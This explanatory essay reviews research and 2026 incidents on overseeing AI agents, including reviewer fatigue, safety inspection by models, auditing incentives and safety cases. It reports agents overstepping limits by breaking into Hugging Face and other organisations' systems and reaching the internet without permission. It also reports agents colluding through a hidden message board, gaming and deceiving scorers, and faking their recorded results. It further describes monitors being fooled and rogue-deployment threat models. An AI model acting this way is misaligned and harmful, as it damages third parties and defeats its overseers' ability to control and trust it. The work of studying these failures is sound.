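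Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, mostly research papers, to see which controls they described clearly. Of these, 37 clearly described records of the agent's actions, but only six clearly described the points at which someone could step in. Four made clear whether the checker was independent of the agent, and two explained how to repair a mistake. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. Developers may also have controls they don't describe in public.

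*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the shift towards summaries becomes part of a feedback loop. People who no longer do a task lose some of the skill they need to judge it, which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Tired or less skilled supervisors then approve fluent explanations more quickly. If a developer uses those approvals as a sign of success in training, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these get even less scrutiny.

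In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on approval made errors harder for people to catch, which supports one part of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility but don't test it. A developer could weaken the loop by rewarding only approvals that a later, more careful review confirms.

### Choosing not to look

A supervisor may also prefer not to know what an agent is doing. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published experiments on what they called moral wiggle room. Participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In one version, they knew which option paid them more but not how much the stranger would get, which they could find out for free. Many chose not to find out and took the larger payment. The uncertainty gave them an excuse to be selfish while still appearing fair.

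This is wilful ignorance. It differs from rational inattention because the information was free, so saving money or effort can't explain the decision not to look. A manager has a similar reason to leave a safety report unopened if reading a bad one would mean having to delay a product launch.

An AI system acting for someone else may also have to decide whether to check the evidence before it acts. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested four models on decisions about launching systems in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. Each model could launch immediately or inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned zero. In the main comparisons, inspecting the evidence deducted between zero and 60 points.

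These scores give a standard for rational inattention. Suppose a problem exists with probability p and would certainly make the launch fail. Launching without looking earns 100 − 250p on average. Inspecting at cost c, and cancelling if there is a problem, earns 100 − 100p − c. Inspection is therefore worthwhile when

c < 150p

Inspection is worth up to 15 points at a probability of 10% and up to 105 points at 70%. The second figure is more than was ever deducted for an inspection.

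The first column below covers the main experiment, and the others cover 50 scenarios that Tafveez selected for a closer test. In the last column, inspection was free, but finding a problem created a duty to fix it and might delay or cancel the launch.

| Model | Inspected in main experiment | Free inspection | Inspection cost 60 | Free, with a duty and possible cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
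| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 48% | 100% | 18% | 40% |

When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty to fix problems, o3 inspected 86% of the time and Sonnet 96%. The models seem to have shown rational inattention more than wilful ignorance, since they mostly avoided costs and threats to their score, not the duty to fix what they found. None of their explanations for skipping an inspection expressed a wish not to know, but this is weaker evidence because the explanations often left out factors that had changed the models' decisions.

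The models weren't consistently rational either. They responded strongly to how serious a problem might be: o3 inspected 15% of the time for negligible problems and 89% for the most serious. But raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. This weak response is partly reasonable, since a harmless problem isn't worth finding however likely it is. In a follow-up test that raised the probability in cases where Sonnet had skipped the inspection, Sonnet nearly always mentioned the increase in its explanation but changed its decision only 30% of the time.

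The prompts told the models that evidence was available and what it would cost, so the experiment didn't test whether they would notice missing evidence on their own, as deployed agents often must. Still, the effect of cost suggests that safety checks shouldn't count against an agent's time or computing budget.

### Assumptions, fewer approvals and planted errors

An agent can help its supervisor by stating the assumptions it made. In the first Magentic-UI study, only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the aquarium's prices. A user who sees that assumption in a list can correct it immediately. Participants in the later studies valued such lists, and some used them to find errors. But a list can't include an assumption that the agent doesn't recognise. In the third study, the display with assumptions also didn't help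 participants catch more wrong answers. Lists are probably better at revealing a misunderstanding about what the user wants than a mistake about the facts.

Asking for fewer approvals deals with fatigue more directly. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a coding agent that can take everyday, low-risk actions inside a restricted environment without review but must stop for review before riskier ones. The review should come before any action that is hard to reverse because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, a request made after a payment has gone through is too late.

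In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and hands approvals back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic studied sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that users hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

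Testers approved many dangerous commands early in their sessions, so cutting the number of requests might achieve little without the classifier. In an earlier test, though, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned that it wasn't a replacement for careful human review of critical systems. Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to make the remaining reviews more careful, such as grouping related actions and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

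Yin and colleagues proposed using planted errors to pay reviewers for attention, but the errors can also measure it. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. A firm would need many planted errors to judge one person. If a reviewer catches ten out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Results for a whole team would be more precise and less likely to be used to judge individual employees, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

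Showing reviewers what they missed may also improve their checking. Halfway through the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Every participant received this feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice instead. If feedback was the cause, reviewers might benefit more from seeing the planted errors they missed than from a general instruction to be careful. They would probably need to see new planted errors often if a single correct task is enough to make their attention fade.

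## Incidents in which warning signs were missed or not acted on

A fault can be missed because a reviewer overlooks it, or because one team sees it while another team, unaware of it, decides whether the work should continue. The second happened at OpenAI in 2026, when staff first saw AI agents getting around their restrictions about six weeks before agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

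OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. Many received tasks that were probably impossible. Some of these agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. Together they looked for ways to cheat, eventually on other companies' systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents using the service as a message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

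### Six weeks of warnings

The dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and July 13.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
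| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashed the package service, and responders found unauthorised administrator access | They took the service offline, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
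| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to the package service | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

By July 5, two groups at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board. The leaders in charge of the July 5 incident had strong evidence of a break-in but didn't know that agents were working together, so it may have looked to them like an ordinary security problem with one server.

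OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack indirectly. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems had set off the July 19 alert, but that activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so the two companies might have made the connection without the alert, but probably later.

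OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the June alert but relied on OpenAI's report for the facts. Wijk and colleagues' investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. Evidence about what staff knew, and when, therefore comes mainly from the company's own account, which doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue.

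### Tests that no monitor was reading

Before the incident, OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal coding agents' work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says this was because it had concentrated on internal coding and paid less attention to research work.

The company had also deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because they would have kept the test from measuring the model's full ability. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads, which could have followed every run without changing the results unless it found something serious enough for staff to intervene. As it was, agents with unusually dangerous skills had less oversight than agents doing routine programming.

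The warning signs would have been easy for a monitor to spot. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. OpenAI also found that agents were highly explicit about trying to deceive the automated scorer, though it found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, which agrees with the replay mentioned earlier. This is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but when OpenAI reviewed past runs, it improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour its investigation had uncovered. A monitor tuned on one attack will tend to do better on that attack than on the next one, and OpenAI hasn't said how much the deployed system benefits from these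 improvements.

OpenAI also hasn't published how many false alarms the same system would have raised over those weeks. If there had been hundreds, staff might have dismissed the real warning along with them.

A timely alert is useful only if someone acts on it. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, much earlier than the warning OpenAI claims for its new monitor. Responders investigated the alert and correctly traced it to the agents, but they let the test continue.

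### From an alert to a decision to stop

A network scan is ambiguous during a hacking test, because the test asks agents to attack software. Staff may also have seen many similar false alarms. OpenAI hasn't published how many, and without that number an outsider can't tell whether the June 27 decision was careless or a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

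Staff can be justified in pausing a test without being sure that an attack is under way. Suppose that pausing for a day costs $100,000 and letting a real attack continue costs $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 1%. A responder who thinks an alert is 90% likely to be harmless should still pause the test, although many people would let it run.

After the incident, OpenAI introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish, within 30 minutes of being paged, that the alert is a false positive. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so up to an hour could go by before the activity is paused, even if both steps go to plan.

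The rule could have made a difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's systems, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If someone had received the page immediately and treated it as severe, the deadline would have been 12:33. On June 27, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they couldn't have dismissed it as a false positive, but the rule would have required a pause only if that alert had counted as severe.

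This is the kind of commitment that the inspection game calls for, and staff may be tempted to drop it for the same reason. If most pauses prove unnecessary, responders may start dismissing alerts as false too quickly, or classing them as less severe. OpenAI could check for this by reviewing a sample of dismissed alerts. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers a page, and eventually on automatic shutdown for severe problems.

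OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### A repair that left the cause in place

The restart on July 7 shows why the last of those rules matters. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the credentials that agents had been sharing, blocked the weakness they had used to gain administrator access, and rebuilt the package service, which erased the message board as a side effect. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

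The repair closed one route but didn't change what had led agents to look for one. The models were the same, and some had been in training while the earlier message board existed. Many of the tasks were still impossible, or close to it. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more computing power to keep trying.

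OpenAI later found an earlier cause in its training records. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to access. In some cases this helped them complete a task, and training rewarded them for it. The reasoning that revealed this trend existed before the attack, but OpenAI measured the trend only afterwards.

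Security teams routinely restore broken servers, but preventing a recurrence here also required someone to ask why the agents had sought access and to delay the restart until they knew. OpenAI is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. It is also making more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

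### What it costs to find out afterwards

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, and their work shows in unusual detail how much effort checking takes after an incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They concentrated on activity from July 7 to 13.

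| Resource or material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investigators | 3 |
| Days on site | 6 |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300 |
| Messages and files from the board | More than 70,000 |
| Cost of using AI models for the analysis | About $400,000, in credits supplied by OpenAI |

The model costs alone come to about $300 per transcript. Reading all 1,300 transcripts by hand would have been impossible in the time available, because many ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. If every transcript were that long, reading them all would take 65 years of full-time work.

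The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so checking their work became a large task.

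GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. When it reviewed other agents' transcripts, it often adopted their point of view. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

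Some of the records were also false. Agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked on ways to fake the recorded results of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked result. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful fakes would have been harder to find.

The investigators planned to stay two days and began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time with a much fuller set of transcripts, and they significantly revised their report after each return visit. A company that stopped after the first two days would have had a less complete account and might not have known what was missing.

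The investigation helped explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which an alert could not have done. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by looking up solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the correct answers but thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that already had them.

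### Activity that nobody reviewed in time

METR had warned about weak monitoring before the attack. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies monitored them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find it or shut it down.

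METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI system, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the researcher could plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes.

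The Hugging Face attack doesn't neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the runs and could end them. It still shows the limits of one of METR's reassuring conclusions, that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. OpenAI's agents hid very little from human reviewers, and responders connected them to Hugging Face within about a day of the July 19 alert. But before that, responders had investigated twice and let testing continue or resume, without recognising how much the agents were doing together.

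At Anthropic, the evidence went unread for longer. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed were involved.

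Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In all four runs that affected one of the organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack. Anthropic accepts that checking the internet connections beforehand, monitoring the tests as they ran or reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner.

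Once the company looked, it identified all three incidents within a day. It only had to check whether a model had reached the internet, which was much easier than explaining why hundreds of agents had cooperated, as Wijk and colleagues did. A developer could run narrow searches routinely and investigate in depth only when a search finds something.

Random sampling would have been a poor substitute. A 5% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have had to review nearly 40% of the runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

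### How many incidents remain unfound

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This figure comes from one company's hacking tests, in which models had instructions to attack and lacked some of their usual safeguards, so it isn't the rate at which AI systems break into real organisations. It also includes only what the review found. If the search caught half of all such incidents, three others would remain in the records.

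OpenAI's figures are even harder to turn into a rate. The 700 agents that joined the attack read one another's messages and shared what they discovered, so their failures were not independent. Without the message board, many of them might never have thought of Hugging Face. The attack is closer to a single event, and we can't estimate from one event how often the next hundred large tests would go wrong.

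Conspicuous incidents are also more likely to become known. OpenAI's agents drew attention on July 5 because they had crashed a service. Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic began its search only because another company had disclosed an incident. Agents that used fewer resources and damaged nothing might have gone unnoticed in all of these cases.

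In an account prompted by the July attack, OpenAI also reported that on May 26, agents in a separate run used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

A developer could also estimate what its searches miss by planting realistic records of made-up incidents among real transcripts. If a search found 12 of 20 planted incidents and three real ones, the best estimate would be five real incidents in total, two of them not yet found. With so few cases, the true number could easily be higher or lower.

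## Evidence on outside oversight of AI developers

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI and Anthropic handled their 2026 incidents comes from the companies themselves. An AI developer is itself an agent whose principals are its users, regulators and the public, and they can't see what its models did in training or how carefully its staff investigate an alert. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators understand a developer's systems less well than the developer does.

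A developer's interests also differ from the public's. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents expected losses of $4 million to the developer and $20 million to everyone else. The safeguard is worth $24 million in total, but the developer saves money by leaving it out. A developer that finds a serious fault also has a reason to understate it, because a frank report could delay a profitable release.

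Self-interest can also lead developers to favour safety. John Strand, who owns a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a model going rogue is a business risk for its developer. Without outside pressure, how much checking firms will pay for depends on who bears the losses.

### When firms buy too little verification

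Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which many firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem. Capacity spent on the unauthorised task is "diverted". The agent chooses the diverted amount, b, to maximise

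m × (profit from useful work) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

Here ψ measures how much the agent values the unauthorised task, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion loses its appeal. The share of profit that people expect to keep, m, falls as total diversion rises, because diversion makes a common loss more likely. A common loss destroys part of the whole economy's output, as might happen if agents damaged systems that many firms share.

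Market prices partly restrain diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable, and because the agent also values profit, it diverts less than it would at the old wage. The common risk weakens this restraint by lowering expected profit while leaving the agent's reward for the unauthorised task unchanged. In one of Pinter's examples, where a common loss would destroy 99% of output, the same economy can settle at about 3% or about 87% diversion, depending on what agents expect.

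Firms can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which reduces ψ. If AI capacity is fixed and there is no common risk, firms in this model buy too much verification. Each firm estimates its benefit at the current wage. But when all firms verify more, AI agents do more useful work, firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work becomes less profitable, so the agents divert more than each firm expected, and verification achieves less.

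Risk shared across firms can reverse this result. A firm that verifies more makes every other firm slightly safer, but ignores that benefit when deciding how much to spend. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 37% of capacity, and there is about a 4% chance of a loss that halves output. By the model's formulas, the ignored benefit is then about four times as large as the wage effect, so firms verify too little. If the chance of the loss were about 1%, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

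Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification helps more reliably. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output holds steady while diversion falls. In Pinter's model, this raises welfare whenever diversion adds to the common risk, as long as feedback from that risk isn't strong enough to make diversion self-reinforcing. A subsidy for verification might not have the same effect, because firms might respond by changing their capacity in other ways.

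Nobody has measured the common risk. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a loss probability between 0.1% and 1.3%. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and it provides little evidence about real economies.

The firms in the model know exactly what their AI agents value, so secrecy doesn't explain the shortfall in verification. A developer with nothing to hide could still check too little because other people bear part of the loss. A real developer may also know about faults that outsiders can't see. An outside audit can reveal them, but only if the auditor has good reason to report what it finds.

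### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit yearly audits, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to randomly place about half of 473 plants under new audit rules for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

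| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

In a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

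Under the old system, the regulator certified auditors, renewed their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could disqualify those who filed false reports. Even so, the average audit fee was well below the cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them. Many false readings were just under the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

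Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that Duflo and colleagues belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1%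 of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The trial introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on one another. For example, back-checks would be weak if plants could still hire lenient auditors, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. In 2015, the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

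### From factories to AI developers

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient, whether the client makes textiles or AI models. To reduce this incentive, a public body or an industry fund could choose and pay the evaluators of AI developers. A second evaluator could also repeat some of the first evaluator's tests but, as in the inspection game, would have to keep checking even after the first became reliable.

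Back-checks are harder to design for AI than for pollution. Two engineers with the same equipment can measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. Evaluators of an AI system often disagree about which tests matter, and they have no agreed threshold for calling a model unsafe. An evaluator paid for agreeing with a second evaluator might also copy the usual methods instead of looking for new faults.

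The tested system may also behave differently when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Repeating the same test would only have given the same misleading result. The paper also mentions printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them after a software update, with a delay of several months built in to avoid detection.

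Plants in Gujarat could prepare for audits too, because auditors scheduled their visits. Unannounced back-checks made preparing harder. The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be letting evaluators examine records of ordinary use and training that the developer hadn't selected, which requires access to its internal systems.

Random assignment is also less practical in a small market. The Gujarat trial had between 34 and 42 audit firms each year, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. If there were three evaluators, a developer would have a one in three chance of being assigned the most lenient one. Frequent rotation would also waste the time an evaluator had spent learning how one developer's systems work.

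In Gujarat, an honest report could lead the regulator to close a polluting plant or cut off its electricity. The trial provides no evidence that plants would have cut pollution without that threat. An AI audit that only informs the public relies on customers, investors and politicians to respond.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research were not paid for their August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so a fee could not have biased it. METR's standard policy is not to accept payment for such assessments, though it accepts free use of a company's models. OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It limited the investigators to studying June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents in training.

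OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed no more than 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning in the public report, although the investigators' private report to the company contained over 100. The investigators paraphrased other quotations. They also changed the public report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

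Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Readers learn more from this statement than they would from silence, but they have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

A need for continued access can influence an evaluator much as a need for fees can. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a critical report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their substantive conclusions.

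There is no sign that these pressures reversed a finding, and the investigators publicly disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. But an outsider can't compare the published report with one written without such pressures. The back-checks in Gujarat made that kind of comparison possible.

### A safety case with missing evidence

Outsiders can also review a developer's published safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend.

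DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about one day a week for three months examining the safety case. They found that several of its steps rested on assumptions.

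| Part of the safety case | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| The model cannot cause "severe harm" | The case did not define severe harm |
| The model is for "internal deployment" | The case did not explain which teams would use it, for what, or under what oversight |
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" but gave only a short analogy with human employees |
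| Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness | The cited sources supported only the weaker claim that this ability matters for safety |

The missing description of internal deployment matters because Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. A model that edits the code behind those services can do more damage than one that a few researchers use in isolation. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind meant to assess the language model alone or together with its tools and safeguards.

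The reviewers challenged the claim about stealth with two examples in which a single bad software change caused damage without anyone needing to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, an error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger because the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Both examples show that access to an important system can sometimes matter more than stealth, but since both were accidents, they don't show that an AI system could cause such damage deliberately without anyone noticing in time.

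The reviewers also wanted the case to state what would make it invalid. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so a developer will probably improve it. An argument that depends on the model lacking this awareness could soon be out of date.

These findings don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had unpublished evidence or had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument, which made the review possible. A purely voluntary system can penalise openness, because a developer that published nothing would have avoided this criticism.

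### Delays before the public finds out

Outsiders can review an incident only once somebody knows it happened. In one case, an AI system accessed a portal for Medicare, an American public health insurance programme, on June 18, 2026. The developer learned of this in August and reported it to the government on September 10, which was 12 weeks after the access.

More than six weeks of that delay passed before the developer knew about the access, and at least ten more days passed between its discovery and the report. A legal deadline for reporting incidents could shorten the time between discovery and report, but it would not speed up discovery. If the deadline started at discovery, it could even discourage a developer from looking. Regular searches by the developer, or by evaluators with access to its records, could uncover incidents sooner.

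### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to what its own risk assessment staff have. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

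METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic gives a middle tier of evaluators less information but lets them publish without its approval. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

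| Arrangement | Money | What evaluators can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Data about one incident, within dates OpenAI set | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic's criteria require financial independence | Most of what a risk assessment employee can see | Redactions only in narrow categories |
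| White House accord, September 2026 | Left open | Left open | Left open |

The company chooses the evaluator in all three arrangements. METR's terms at Anthropic give it much more freedom than it had at OpenAI, but Anthropic offered the access voluntarily, and an evaluator that wants to keep that access may still hesitate to judge the company harshly. Public comment on redactions gives some protection, because Anthropic can't quietly remove an embarrassing finding.

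Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord, which encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that questions remained about who would fund evaluators, what access they would have and to whom they would report. A company could probably satisfy the accord with an arrangement far weaker than Anthropic's.

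OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI is retreating from that stronger pledge.

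Outside evaluators' access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and an outsider can't tell which account is right. But if other employees believe Balesni and Korbak, they may tell evaluators less, even when the company's written rules allow them to speak.

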